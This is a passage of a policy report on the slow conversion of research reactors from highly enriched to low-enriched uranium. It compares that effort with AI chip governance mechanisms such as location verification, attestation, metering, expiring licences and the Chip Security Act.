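Planners first expected to qualify uranium-molybdenum fuel in 2010 or 2011, then moved the date to 2022. The 2016 estimates implied that the standard foil would be qualified in about 2027 and HFIR's version a year later. Each reactor would then need its own licence and its first load of fuel.

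Part of the delay comes from how long the tests take. Designing an experiment and making the plates can take a year or more. The plates then spend six months to a year in a reactor, often longer, and another six to nine months cooling before anyone can examine them. A full experiment takes two to four years, and the regulator's review adds one to three. A failed test can therefore delay the programme by several years even if engineers find the cause quickly, and in this case finding the causes and testing the remedies took more than a decade. Many of the tests also have to run in ATR or BR2, two of the reactors the fuel is meant for.

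The most recent official schedule with a date for each American reactor is a roadmap from 2015.

| Reactor | LEU fuel now planned | Conversion date in the 2015 roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | Uranium-molybdenum foil | About 2027 |
| University of Missouri | Uranium-molybdenum foil | About 2027 |
| NIST | Uranium-molybdenum foil | About 2027 |
| ATR and its critical assembly | Uranium-molybdenum foil | About 2029 |
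| HFIR | Silicide since 2019 (foil in the roadmap) | About 2032 |

The 2027 dates now look out of reach. NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors* describes the foil as in its final demonstrations before the agency applies for approval. NNSA has given the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a preliminary report on the fuel's performance, according to Nuclear Engineering International, but the full qualification reports come later.

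In 2025 the programme nearly ended. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2026 Congressional Justification* proposed to stop converting the six American reactors so that NNSA could spend the money on "higher priority national security work". The department would have used leftover funds to finish the tests then under way and file the data. Its request for reactor conversion and uranium supply fell from $143 million to $63 million.

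Congress provided $143 million anyway. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* confirms that part of this money was for the American high-performance reactors and will pay for work through fiscal year 2027. Its chapter on conversion gives no new date for any of them. The NRC and NNSA scheduled two days of closed talks for June 2026 on qualifying the foil, manufacturing it and taking the steps needed to convert the MIT, NIST and Missouri reactors (NRC, *Closed Meeting with DOE NNSA on HEU to LEU Conversion*, 2026).

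Cancellation would have let those three reactors keep using HEU, because the 1986 rule requires conversion only when a suitable fuel exists. The National Academies observed that the reactors' operators accepted the idea of conversion but were not seriously planning for it, because the date was still 12 to 17 years away.

### A halfway fuel

Because of those dates, the National Academies proposed a temporary fuel in 2016. Silicide at 4.8 gU/cm3 was already approved and familiar. It fell short only because LEU holds too little uranium-235 in the space available, and somewhat higher enrichment would make up the difference. The committee estimated that nearly all the high-performance reactors could run on silicide at 45% enrichment or less without losing performance, and could switch within about five years. The reactors would change to LEU when the new fuels were ready.

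The last column below is the weapon-grade uranium that each reactor would not have needed between that switch and its expected conversion to LEU.

| Reactor | Weapon-grade HEU used per year (kg) | Enrichment needed with approved silicide | Weapon-grade HEU avoided (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATR | 120 | 35–40% | 1,080 |
| HFIR | 80 | 35–40% | 960 |
| Grenoble | 55 | About 27% | 382 |
| FRM II | 38 | 50–60% | 456 |
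| BR2 | 29 | About 27% | 203 |
| University of Missouri | 24 | About 45% | 168 |
| NIST | 13 | About 25% | 91 |
| MIT | 8 | About 35% | 56 |

The total is about 3.4 tonnes, and ATR and HFIR account for 60% of it. These figures are rough because the committee scaled the enrichments from earlier studies by a simple ratio and did not check whether each core would stay cool enough. It wanted a short study to settle the exact enrichment level. The United States would then dilute the 20 tonnes of HEU it had reserved for research reactors to that level, which would have made the change hard to undo.

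To measure the security gain, the committee scored each enrichment by dividing the amount of fuel a reactor needs by the amount a bomb would need, with weapon-grade fuel set at 1. At 45% enrichment, a reactor uses about twice as much uranium, but a bomb needs about 3.4 times as much, so the score falls to about 0.59. At 20% it falls to 0.32. Even at 45%, the top of its range, the temporary fuel would have delivered about 60% of the benefit of full conversion. On Glaser's combined score, which also counts plutonium and the slower chain reaction in less enriched uranium, it would have delivered nearly 80%.

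The committee acknowledged the main objections. Uranium at 45% is still HEU, and a government that had spent decades asking others to respect the 20% limit would be approving a fuel above it. The committee answered that relaxing the limit would get reactors off weapon-grade fuel quickly and let the United States permanently dilute its HEU reserve. Operators would have to go through two conversions and pay for two sets of safety analyses and licences, and the committee suspected that they would rather do nothing. It replied that the alternative was to do nothing for two decades. A temporary fuel might also weaken the case for funding the permanent one, although the committee insisted that work on LEU should continue at full speed.

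There is little sign that anyone took up the proposal. The International Panel on Fissile Materials reported that BR2 was still using 93% enriched fuel in 2026. The uranium licensed for BR2 in 2023 was meant to last until the reactor could change directly to LEU. GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026) still lists the 20 tonnes as HEU for research reactors and medical isotopes, with the supply expected to last until 2040.

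The committee's case has grown stronger in the decade since, because the American reactors are still waiting for LEU fuel. By the committee's estimates, they could have been using the temporary fuel since about 2021. Together they use about 245 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, so by late 2026 the switch would have avoided the use of more than a tonne in the United States alone.

### The first to switch: BR2 and Kyoto

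BR2 in Belgium is closer to conversion than any of the American reactors, and it will use the European backup fuel, high-density silicide. By the National Academies' rough ratio, silicide at 5.8 gU/cm3 would have needed about 22% enrichment in BR2, just above the LEU limit. A small improvement in the fuel or core design could close that gap.

The operator, SCK CEN, ran three LEU elements in the reactor over two operating cycles in 2023, as it reports in *BR2 uses low-enriched uranium as fuel*. Framatome, the French company that owns CERCA, then supplied test assemblies of its own. The reactor's director, Steven Van Dyck, said in World Nuclear News' *Framatome to supply low-enriched fuel for Belgium's BR2 research reactor* that these had performed well enough to qualify Framatome as a supplier. SCK CEN and Framatome have signed a supply contract, and Framatome is preparing for full-scale production.

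SCK CEN once planned to convert BR2 in 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgian research reactor tests high-performance LEU fuel*. It has now submitted its safety case and is seeking approval in 2027, NucNet reported. That would be a delay of about a year, which is short by the standards of this programme. The National Academies had expected BR2 to convert at about that time, though with a different fuel.

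The Kyoto critical assembly received a uranium-molybdenum fuel before any of the powerful reactors did. NNSA calls the fuel the first of its kind, and CERCA made hundreds of its small clad pieces. But a critical assembly produces almost no power, so its fuel never accumulates the damage that made the test plates swell. Kyoto's conversion is good evidence that manufacturers can produce and clad the alloy in quantity, but it isn't evidence of how the alloy would hold up in a reactor like BR2 or ATR.

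### FRM II

The conversion programme inadvertently made Germany's FRM II reactor, at Garching near Munich, harder to convert. The Technical University of Munich built it to run on HEU, despite American objections. It has operated since 2005 at 20 megawatts and is among the world's strongest neutron sources.

FRM II's designers used weapon-grade uranium in the dense silicide fuel that RERTR had developed for conversion. This gave the reactor a very compact core with a high flux for its power, but left little room in the fuel layer for the extra uranium that LEU requires. With silicide at the approved density, the reactor would need uranium enriched to between 50 and 60%. Dispersed uranium-molybdenum would reduce the enrichment only to about 30%. Of the fuels under development, only the foil could reduce it below 20%.

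The university has worked on the foil with Framatome since 2019. They finished developing it in 2023 and agreed in 2024 to produce it on an industrial scale. *Fuel plates milestone for FRM-II conversion* (World Nuclear News, November 2026) reported that CERCA had made the first two plates at their final dimensions. Bavaria is paying for most of the programme through the university, with help from European projects.

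The two plates contain depleted uranium, which has less uranium-235 than natural uranium. Depleted uranium behaves like the real fuel in the workshop, so CERCA can use it to practise rolling, cladding and inspection, but not to learn how the fuel will behave under irradiation. CERCA's next task is a test assembly with LEU foil, which is due to go into a reactor in 2028. If irradiation, cooling, examination and licensing take as long as the National Academies roughly estimated, FRM II will not convert before about 2031. In 2016 the National Academies committee estimated that it would convert in 2032.

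ATR is the foil's largest customer in the United States, and FRM II is the only reactor in Europe that needs it. CERCA's line would therefore have a single main customer, which would make the same problem of fixed costs more severe. That may be why a state government had to pay for the line.

### Where the low-enriched uranium will come from

A converted reactor still needs fresh uranium every year, and the United States has no large plant that enriches uranium to 19.75%. The country makes most of its research reactor fuel by diluting surplus HEU from the weapons programme. Each kilogram of weapon-grade uranium yields a little under 5 kg of LEU, but replacing that kilogram in a reactor takes 5.6 to 9.4 kg of LEU. Conversion will therefore use up the surplus faster than the HEU-fuelled reactors do now.

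The amounts are not large. BWXT's American customers received about 210 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year in the decade before 2016, equivalent to 1.2 to 2 tonnes of LEU. In May 2026, Nuclear News' *NNSA receives largest-ever HALEU shipment from Japan for use by U.S. industry* reported that 1.7 tonnes had arrived from a Japanese research facility, roughly a year's supply for those reactors.

That shipment went to developers of new power reactors, who now want far more of the same material. The Energy Department expects to have 23.4 tonnes available for them by the end of 2030, and its officials told GAO that demand will probably exceed what the department can supply before a commercial market exists. One department forecast puts American companies' needs at 50 tonnes a year by 2035. Only Russia and China can now produce HALEU at scale, and the European company Urenco does not expect to start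 production until the early 2030s.

The office that converts research reactors has become one of the main suppliers to developers of new power reactors. In fiscal year 2027 it plans to dilute hundreds of kilograms of HEU for new power reactors and for sale to research reactors and isotope producers. It also plans to recover up to 1.5 tonnes of HALEU from scrap for the power reactors. Research reactors have a claim to a modest share of this supply, and a reserve of HEU is set aside for them. But the reserve was sized for reactors that burn HEU. If the American conversions slip into the late 2030s, the new cores will need uranium just as the reserve is due to run out.

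## What the programme achieved and how it counted success

NNSA counts 104 research reactors that the programme has converted or verified as shut down, plus five plants that make medical isotopes, for a total of 109. These figures may be slightly out of date, because in 2025 NNSA called the Kyoto conversion its 111th. The 111 must also include isotope plants and closed reactors, since far fewer reactors than that have switched to LEU.

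*Phasing Out Highly Enriched Uranium Fuel in Naval Propulsion* (Kuperman, 2015), citing NNSA, divides an earlier total into 67 conversions and 20 shutdowns. World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights work to convert research reactors* reports that the IAEA counts 71 conversions since 1978. If the IAEA and NNSA are counting the same reactors, nearly a third of the 104 reactors closed instead of converting.

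The table's totals come from GAO, Kuperman, the National Academies and NNSA. The 2016 figure is from Kuperman's *Avoiding Highly Enriched Uranium for Space Power* (2018).

| Date | Converted | Shut down | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2004 | 39, some still in progress | Not counted | 39 |
| May 2014 | 67 | 20 | 87 |
| 2015 | Not given separately | Not given separately | 90 |
| October 2016 | Not given separately | Not given separately | 96 |
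| Latest | Not given separately | Not given separately | 104 |

Since 2015 the total has grown by only one or two reactors a year.

The number of reactors still using HEU is harder to establish. The newest count, in *The Final Stretch* (Pomper, Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues, 2021), is more than 80, over half of them in Russia. At a July 2015 meeting in Vienna, held by the IAEA and the National Academies to agree on a list, reactor experts identified 72. The number is very unlikely to have risen between 2015 and 2021, because only one new HEU reactor started up and about six Russian ones closed. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2016) summarised another report that put the figure at about 100. The three counts must use different definitions of a research reactor, so comparing them can't show how fast the number is falling.

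### Fewer conversions and more shutdowns

The National Academies obtained yearly figures for 2004 to 2014, the years of the Global Threat Reduction Initiative (GTRI).

| | 2004–2008 | 2009–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversions | 18 (3.6 a year) | 9 (1.5 a year) |
| Shutdowns | 6 (1.2 a year) | 17 (2.8 a year) |
| Both together | 24 (4.8 a year) | 26 (4.3 a year) |
| Russian conversions | 0 | 1 |
| Russian shutdowns | 0 | 7 |

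Conversions fell by more than half, but the combined total of conversions and closures grew only slightly more slowly because more reactors closed. By 2009 many of the reactors that could use an existing LEU fuel had already switched. Most of the others needed a fuel that did not exist yet, or belonged to owners with political or financial reasons to wait.

The programme caused very few of the shutdowns. Its role was to verify that a reactor had closed. According to the National Academies, owners closed reactors because computer simulations had made them obsolete, because the reactors had no work left, or to save money. Two of the 17 later shutdowns were of reactors on a Russian icebreaker, the *Rossiya*.

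Some of the apparent acceleration after 2004 also came from GTRI counting closed reactors in its totals, which RERTR had not done.

The SLOWPOKE-2, a family of small Canadian-designed reactors, illustrates how NNSA's total combines conversions and closures. Seven ran on HEU. Pomper and colleagues report that operators converted two, in Montreal and Jamaica, and decommissioned the other five. Each conversion or closure adds one to the total, although only a conversion requires a substitute fuel and an operator willing to use it. A closure does end a reactor's demand for HEU, and the National Academies accepted it as progress towards using less HEU, provided that all the HEU leaves the site.

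### When a reactor counts as converted

The programme counts a reactor as converted when its operator loads the first LEU assembly. Many operators replace the fuel gradually, so HEU can remain in the core for years afterwards. In 2004, GAO listed 39 reactors as converted but marked at least six of them as only partially converted, including reactors in Australia, Greece and Romania.

Michigan's Ford reactor received its first LEU in 1981. Replacing the rest of the HEU in the core took until 1984, and spent HEU was still on site in 1987. The programme could have dated the conversion to any of these years, but under its definition the reactor converted in 1981.

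Old spent fuel can be a serious risk. In 2004 GAO's auditors visited a foreign storage site where the Energy Department had paid for only minimal security because it considered spent fuel too radioactive for terrorists to handle. The site's operators told the auditors that their fuel had been in storage so long that someone could now handle it and possibly steal it.

### A few reactors use most of the uranium

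The programme counted each reactor as one, however much HEU it used. According to GAO, the 39 reactors on the 2004 list had used about 240 kg of HEU a year, while the 66 that had not converted were using more than 800 kg. So the programme had dealt with 37% of its reactors but only about 23% of their annual HEU use.

Kuperman estimated in 2015 that research reactors worldwide used about 750 kg of HEU a year. The eight large American and European reactors considered for the temporary 45% fuel used about 367 kg of that, or nearly half, and ATR and HFIR alone used more than a quarter of the worldwide total. Although each counts as one conversion, converting ATR would end the use of about 120 kg a year, while Ghana's conversion removed a core of about 1 kg that could have lasted for decades.

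The total also doesn't fall when a new HEU reactor starts up. FRM II, which started up in 2004, uses as much HEU each year as Petten did before its conversion, so it cancelled the saving from converting Petten. Pomper and colleagues expected France's Jules Horowitz test reactor, then under construction, to open with fuel enriched to 27%.

The total also excludes new reactors designed for LEU, although they may be one of the programme's largest achievements. Kuperman counted more than 20 such reactors of over one megawatt since 1980. In 2004 the State Department asked GAO to acknowledge them, and GAO added a footnote.

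### The measures the National Academies proposed

In 2016 the National Academies recommended that the conversion office add five figures to its annual reports:

- how many conversions were in progress, with at least one LEU assembly in the core
- how many were complete, with all fresh and spent HEU gone from the site
- separate totals for fully converted reactors and for closed ones
- how far the programme had reduced the HEU held at reactor sites, including closed reactors
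- how far it had reduced shipments of weapon-grade HEU to reactors that year.

The last two measures would count only the reductions the programme had caused. Governments keep the amounts at particular sites secret, so the committee suggested publishing combined totals.

NNSA does not follow this advice in its current public total. It lists the isotope plants separately but still combines conversions with shutdowns, and it gives no figure for reactors that are partly converted or still have HEU on site.

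NNSA tracks the material it removes, and told Pomper and colleagues that by March 2021 it had removed or diluted 6,810.6 kg of HEU. About 1,634 kg of this was originally American and 2,282 kg Russian. The remaining 2,895 kg was "gap material", which the two programmes for returning American and Russian fuel did not cover. Thirty-three countries and Taiwan had no HEU left.

These figures measure HEU removal more directly than the number of converted reactors does, but not all removals depended on conversion. In 2016 Britain transferred nearly 700 kg of HEU to the United States under a bilateral agreement. That is almost as much as the first 39 converted reactors had used in three years.

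Weight does not measure the danger very well either. Civilian stocks were slightly more than 60 tonnes in 2015, so the removals had reduced the world total only modestly. The National Academies argued that the "true measure of merit" was how vulnerable any single bomb's worth of material was. By that standard, clearing 50 kg of weapon-grade uranium from a poorly guarded site would be worth more than taking a tonne from a well-guarded one. An update of the Energy Department's 2004 estimate, which found 128 sites with at least 20 kg of HEU, would be a better guide to progress than the total of 104.

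### A longer list and a later date

In 2004 the Energy Department planned to convert 105 reactors by 2012. By 2009 the list had grown to 129 reactors and the end date had moved to 2018. The list later grew to 200, and the end date moved to 2035.

The list grew partly because an earlier National Academies committee had recommended in 2009 that NNSA consider including research reactors used for defence. The longer list caused some of the delay, and failed fuel tests and manufacturing problems caused much of the rest.

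Nobody seems to have been certain how many reactors belonged on the list. The programme's budget documents for fiscal year 2015 showed 112 reactors still to convert or close, while the experts in Vienna found 72 that year. Defence reactors presumably account for some of the difference. The programme had dealt with 90 reactors by 2015, which was 45% of the list of 200, or 56% of the 162 reactors in the experts' count (the 90 plus the remaining 72).

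The latest published target for the most difficult conversions is 2035, which Pomper and colleagues reported in 2021 after discussions with NNSA officials. These conversions were once expected by 2013. NNSA's page on new fuels names the large reactors awaiting those fuels but doesn't give an end date or the total number of reactors.

If the list still contains 200 reactors, 96 remain, and the programme would have to convert or verify the closure of more than ten a year to finish by 2035. The most it managed in any year between 2004 and 2014 was eight, in 2008. In 2016 the National Academies already considered the 2035 date highly uncertain, mainly for non-technical reasons such as Russia's refusal to cooperate.

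### What operators reported after converting

The programme promised operators that LEU would not seriously harm their work. Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, a scientist at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, tested this in a 2010 study of reactors that had converted between 2003 and 2007. He described the study in *The Effect of Research Reactor Conversion on Reactor Productivity* (2012).

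He first counted scientific papers from 12 reactors, from three years before each conversion to three years after. He left out papers about the conversion itself and gave each reactor equal weight so that the busiest would not dominate. On average, the number of papers did not change significantly.

He also sent questionnaires to the reactors' managers, because he expected them to hear complaints first. Each questionnaire covered the work done at that reactor, such as making isotopes or training students. Managers rated the effect of conversion on a five-point scale from significant improvement to significant deterioration. About half replied.

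Most managers reported no significant change in isotope production, in neutron activation analysis (a way of identifying the elements in a sample) or in other uses. One reported a significant improvement in isotope production, but that reactor had also changed its methods and run more often. Another reported a problem unrelated to conversion. In a telephone interview, someone at one reactor called the process "pretty awesome" for training nuclear engineers. About 40 people had taken part, mostly students under supervision, and two of them had earned doctorates.

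Dalnoki-Veress listed only 13 reactors, so a 50% response means six or seven replies. He warned that the numbers were very low and that most of the reactors had a low neutron flux. The questions were also worded as positive statements, which can encourage people to agree. The results are reasonable evidence that conversion did not harm small reactors much, but they can't establish what would happen at a reactor like HFIR, whose users depend on high flux.

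A separate survey, by Kevin Alldred and Nigel Mote of the consulting firm International Nuclear Enterprise Group, asked operators directly about flux. Dalnoki-Veress reports that 37% had seen a decrease after conversion, 44% no change and 19% an increase.

Some operators told Alldred and Mote that LEU fuel cost more and that they used more of it, which left them with more spent fuel to dispose of. The American take-back scheme hid part of this cost. As of 2016, the scheme was due to end in May 2019, with a few exceptions, and operators with nowhere else to send their spent fuel would then have to pay for disposal themselves.

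A later survey, which Dalnoki-Veress presented at a European research reactor conference in 2014, had a more favourable result. Kuperman has quoted its conclusion at least twice, that operators "overwhelmingly perceived any negative impacts to be outweighed by positive ones", but he does not give the sample size or the questions. Like the earlier surveys, it covered operators who had already converted, while those who expected to lose most were still using HEU.

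### What the programme cost

GAO's 2004 audit has the clearest account of the programme's early spending. From 1978 to 2003 the programme spent about $139 million in 2003 dollars, mostly on developing fuels. That is about $3.6 million for each of the first 39 conversions. This figure overstates the cost of those conversions, because later ones used the same fuels. But it leaves out the cost of the LEU itself. Foreign owners mostly bought their own, and another part of the Energy Department supplied American universities.

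The department then expected the whole programme to cost $213 million by 2012, and never much more than $10 million in a year. The estimate assumed that at least one of the two uranium-molybdenum fuels would be ready on schedule, and neither was. For fiscal year 2026, Congress provided $143 million for reactor conversion and uranium supply. That is about 14 times the largest annual sum in the 2004 plan, although inflation and the cost of supplying uranium account for part of the difference.

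### What would have happened without it

Most of the shutdowns would probably have happened anyway, since the owners had their own reasons for closing the reactors. The case that the programme changed anything therefore depends mainly on the 70 or so conversions and on the new reactors built for LEU.

The timing of the conversions suggests that the programme caused many of them. From 1978 to mid-2004, while foreign owners were expected to pay for their own fuel, about 1.5 reactors converted a year. The rate more than doubled once GTRI had more money, with 18 reactors converting between 2006 and 2009. These included the six American university reactors whose operators had told GAO they would convert when the department paid. Jamaica's reactor also converted. Its operator could not afford LEU in 2004 and had perhaps 20 years of HEU left, so without help the HEU would probably still be there.

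Russia is the closest thing to a comparison group, because American money and supply rules had little influence over its own reactors. Between 2004 and 2014 Russia closed seven reactors and converted one, and that conversion grew out of joint work with the United States. Other countries closed 16 and converted 26. But Russia differs from them in many other ways, and China converted reactors that did not depend on American fuel, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the programme.

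Some of the converted reactors would have closed before long anyway. Five of the seven HEU-fuelled SLOWPOKE-2 reactors closed without converting, and converting any of them would only have removed the HEU a few years earlier. The benefit is larger at a reactor that would have run for many more years or kept ordering fresh HEU.

The LEU fuels might have appeared without the programme, but probably later and with fewer customers. France had developed a low-enriched fuel, and the Soviet Union was reducing the enrichment of its exports at about the same time as the United States. But most fuel makers had little commercial reason to develop silicide fuel while HEU was easy to buy. The programme also paid for the tests that allowed many operators to use silicide.

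Diplomacy also helped the conversion programme. At a series of Nuclear Security Summits between 2010 and 2016, heads of government made public commitments on nuclear material. Pomper and colleagues write that the United States had spent nearly two decades pressing Ukraine to give up its HEU, and succeeded in 2012 only because of the political pressure around the summits. They found that progress had been considerably slower since the summits ended, although most of the easy conversions were done by then.

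## AI chips with governance mechanisms as the substitute on offer

The conversion programme could ask operators to give up HEU because it could offer them another fuel. An exchange of AI chips also needs a substitute chip that does the same work but lets an outside party check or limit where or how its owner uses it. By late 2026, owners of new chips could get functions that check a chip's location and firmware, but functions that would limit its use were still proposals.

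An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of simple multiplications at once, which is most of the work of training and running an AI model. Data centres link thousands of them together. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Its recent generations, from oldest to newest, are Ampere, Hopper (which includes the widely used H100 and H200), Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Google and several other companies design their own chips.

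A governed chip can be physically identical to an ungoverned one and differ only in its software. This makes it a weaker substitute than low-enriched uranium, which is hard to use in a bomb no matter who holds it. A governed chip calculates as fast as any other, so the protection lasts only as long as the governance mechanism works and someone acts on its results.

Smuggling is the main reason for the current interest in governance mechanisms. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that computers containing Nvidia chips still reach China illegally. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, has few people to trace chips through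 long chains of resellers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the task as almost impossible with the bureau's resources.

### Location by signal delay

A chip's location can be checked by timing its replies. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so

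distance ≤ 200,000 km/s × round-trip time / 2.

A reply that takes 2 milliseconds through optical fibre puts the chip within 200 km of the server. A cautious checker would use the speed of light in a vacuum, which gives 300 km. An owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but couldn't make it arrive sooner than a signal can travel the distance. A smuggled chip in Beijing therefore can't appear to be next to a server in Singapore, as long as its secret key has stayed inside it.

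Each millisecond the message waits in a network or server adds 100 km to the estimate. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so this accuracy requires a nearby landmark and a good connection. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for location checks, gives a looser figure of about 50 miles (80 km). Either level of accuracy would usually be enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not the building.

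A location check also doesn't show who is using the chip. A Chinese company could rent a GPU in Malaysia over the internet, and the chip would pass. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the Commerce Department has new rules on remote access that concern Malaysia and Singapore, and that Nvidia plans to apply them to GPU servers worldwide. If a chip stops replying to the landmark server, the check can't show whether somebody has smuggled it, switched it off or broken it.

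The method already works on older hardware. Dorsey (2026) mentions demonstrations on H100s in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. Alphabet uses something similar to guard its own AI chips against theft, according to two people cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence monitors GPUs and roughly checks their location. Customers install a small program on their servers that sends readings to Nvidia. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and uses these readings and communication delay to judge whether chips are where they should be. Nvidia's technical introduction to the product describes monitoring and attestation in detail but does not mention communication delay, so it is hard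 to know how many of those GPUs have had their location checked that way.

When Nvidia announced the software in December 2025, it stressed that its use was optional. On 30 November 2026 the company said that "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use it, but gave no start date. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* also reported that cloud providers in Southeast Asia would have to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners.

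### Attestation of identity and software

Attestation checks that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, the low-level software that runs it. The chip computes cryptographic fingerprints of its firmware and settings and signs them with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. The agent sends the signed fingerprints to Nvidia's attestation service, which compares them with reference values that Nvidia generated when it built that firmware version and returns a pass or a fail. Fleet Intelligence runs this check every day and whenever the operator asks.

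Passing attestation shows which chip replied and that it had approved firmware at that moment, but not where the chip is or what its owner is doing with it. Attestation does make a location check more credible, because an outsider has little reason to trust a signed reply if the owner could have changed the firmware that produced it.

Nvidia runs the attestation service, and the operator sees the results on a dashboard. A government that wanted to rely on those results would have to trust Nvidia or arrange to receive the evidence directly. Nvidia now sells the mechanism for Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but mainly as a way for operators to look after their own machines.

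### Usage metering

A meter would record how much computing a group of chips had done. The total is

operations = number of chips × peak speed × average utilisation × time.

Ten thousand chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second would do about 10²⁵ operations in 30 days if they ran at 40% of that speed. A regulator could compare this total with what the owner had declared, or with a legal threshold for large training runs.

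Fleet Intelligence already records raw data on utilisation, power, temperature and memory traffic, and it can monitor a fleet in near real time. However, the readings come from a program on the owner's server, and Nvidia designed them to find faults and idle machines. They suit an operator monitoring its own equipment, but a regulator dealing with an operator who wants to hide something would need readings that the operator could not edit.

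Even a trustworthy meter would not show what the chips were used for, because a month of training a new model can take the same total amount of computing as a month of answering customers' questions. To tell them apart, the mechanism would have to examine the computations themselves.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose hardware for that in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder, commissioned the proposal. Its central component is a "guarantee processor" that would sit beside the AI chip and check the chip's work against agreed rules. A secure enclosure would protect both from interference. The chip's owner could then prove that it had followed a rule without showing anyone its model or data.

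*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes several ways to build governance mechanisms into AI chips. A chip designer could integrate the hardware into a new chip, or an engineer could add it to an existing one. One version would reuse the network interface controller, the component that connects a chip to others in a cluster. All of these are only designs, so data centres can't buy any of them yet.

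### Licences that expire

The other three mechanisms report on a chip, whereas an expiring licence would stop or slow it after a set date unless the issuer sent a new one. Each licence would be a signed message with the chip's identity and an end date, and the chip would check the signature before it ran. The chip would need a clock or counter that its owner could not reset.

Shorter licences would stop thieves sooner but give hospitals, banks and everyone else who relies on the chips less time to deal with a fault in the licensing service. If each licence lasted 30 days and owners renewed every 15, a stolen chip could work for up to 30 days after the theft, while an honest owner would always have at least 15 days left on the licence if the service broke down.

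A licence limits who can keep using a chip, but it does not show the issuer what the owner does between renewals. It would also give the issuer leverage over the owner, much as regular fuel deliveries gave the United States leverage over the operators of reactors that burned fuel quickly.

Reuters reported in 2025 that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who has designed computer chips, wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The bill that Congress advanced left this out. Foster now plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and make the chip verify the licence before it could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). No major chip maker is known to sell AI chips with such a licence. Tom's Hardware reported that it was unclear whether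 Nvidia could disable a chip remotely.

### The Chip Security Act

Location checks are the mechanism closest to becoming law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the sponsors of the House version included Foster and Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the Senate's annual defence bill would include the Act and two other chip bills.

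Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the defence bill on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker the sponsors needed to agree. By the next day, the final text had not appeared and the act was not yet law. It will probably pass, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

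The likely contents are visible in Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a version offered for the House defence bill in June. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The department could choose from:

- regular inspections or inventories at the buyer's site
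- regular statements from an American or other trusted company that it still has all its chips
- location checks by signal delay, using software or firmware
- any other method that gives "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

An exporter might therefore comply through inspections or paperwork without supplying any chips with governance mechanisms. The requirements also do not cover chips inside the United States. A chip already in a foreign data centre would need a mechanism only if it went to another country or a new user. The Commerce Department could verify the location of chips already exported and keep a register of them, but would not have to.

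Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out two weaknesses in the version the House committee passed. "Periodic" inspections need not be a surprise, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors came. Nuclear inspectors deal with this by adding unannounced visits to scheduled ones. The later version also has longer deadlines, giving Commerce a year to require the basic mechanisms instead of the 180 days in the 2025 bill.

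Stronger mechanisms could take much longer. Commerce would have two years to assess them and up to two more to require them, if it chose to. With enactment in December 2026, the requirement could come as late as the end of 2030.

### Which chips could gain the function by an update

An owner who can install a governance mechanism by updating a server or its firmware does not need a new chip. Reactor operators had no such option, because nobody can lower the enrichment of fuel already inside a reactor. Whether a chip needs to be exchanged depends on its age and on which function the outside party wants.

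Locating chips by signal delay is the easiest mechanism to add. The CAIS Action Fund argues that a software update is enough, and the demonstrations on H100s support this for at least one older generation. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reported that Nvidia planned to start with Blackwell because it has stronger attestation and security than Hopper and Ampere, and that Nvidia was looking at options for older chips.

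| Nvidia generation | Monitoring with Fleet Intelligence | Attestation with Fleet Intelligence | Location by signal delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell and Vera Rubin | Yes | Yes | Planned for Blackwell first |
| Hopper | Yes | No | Demonstrated on H100s |
| Ampere and older | Not on the supported list | No | Under study at Nvidia |

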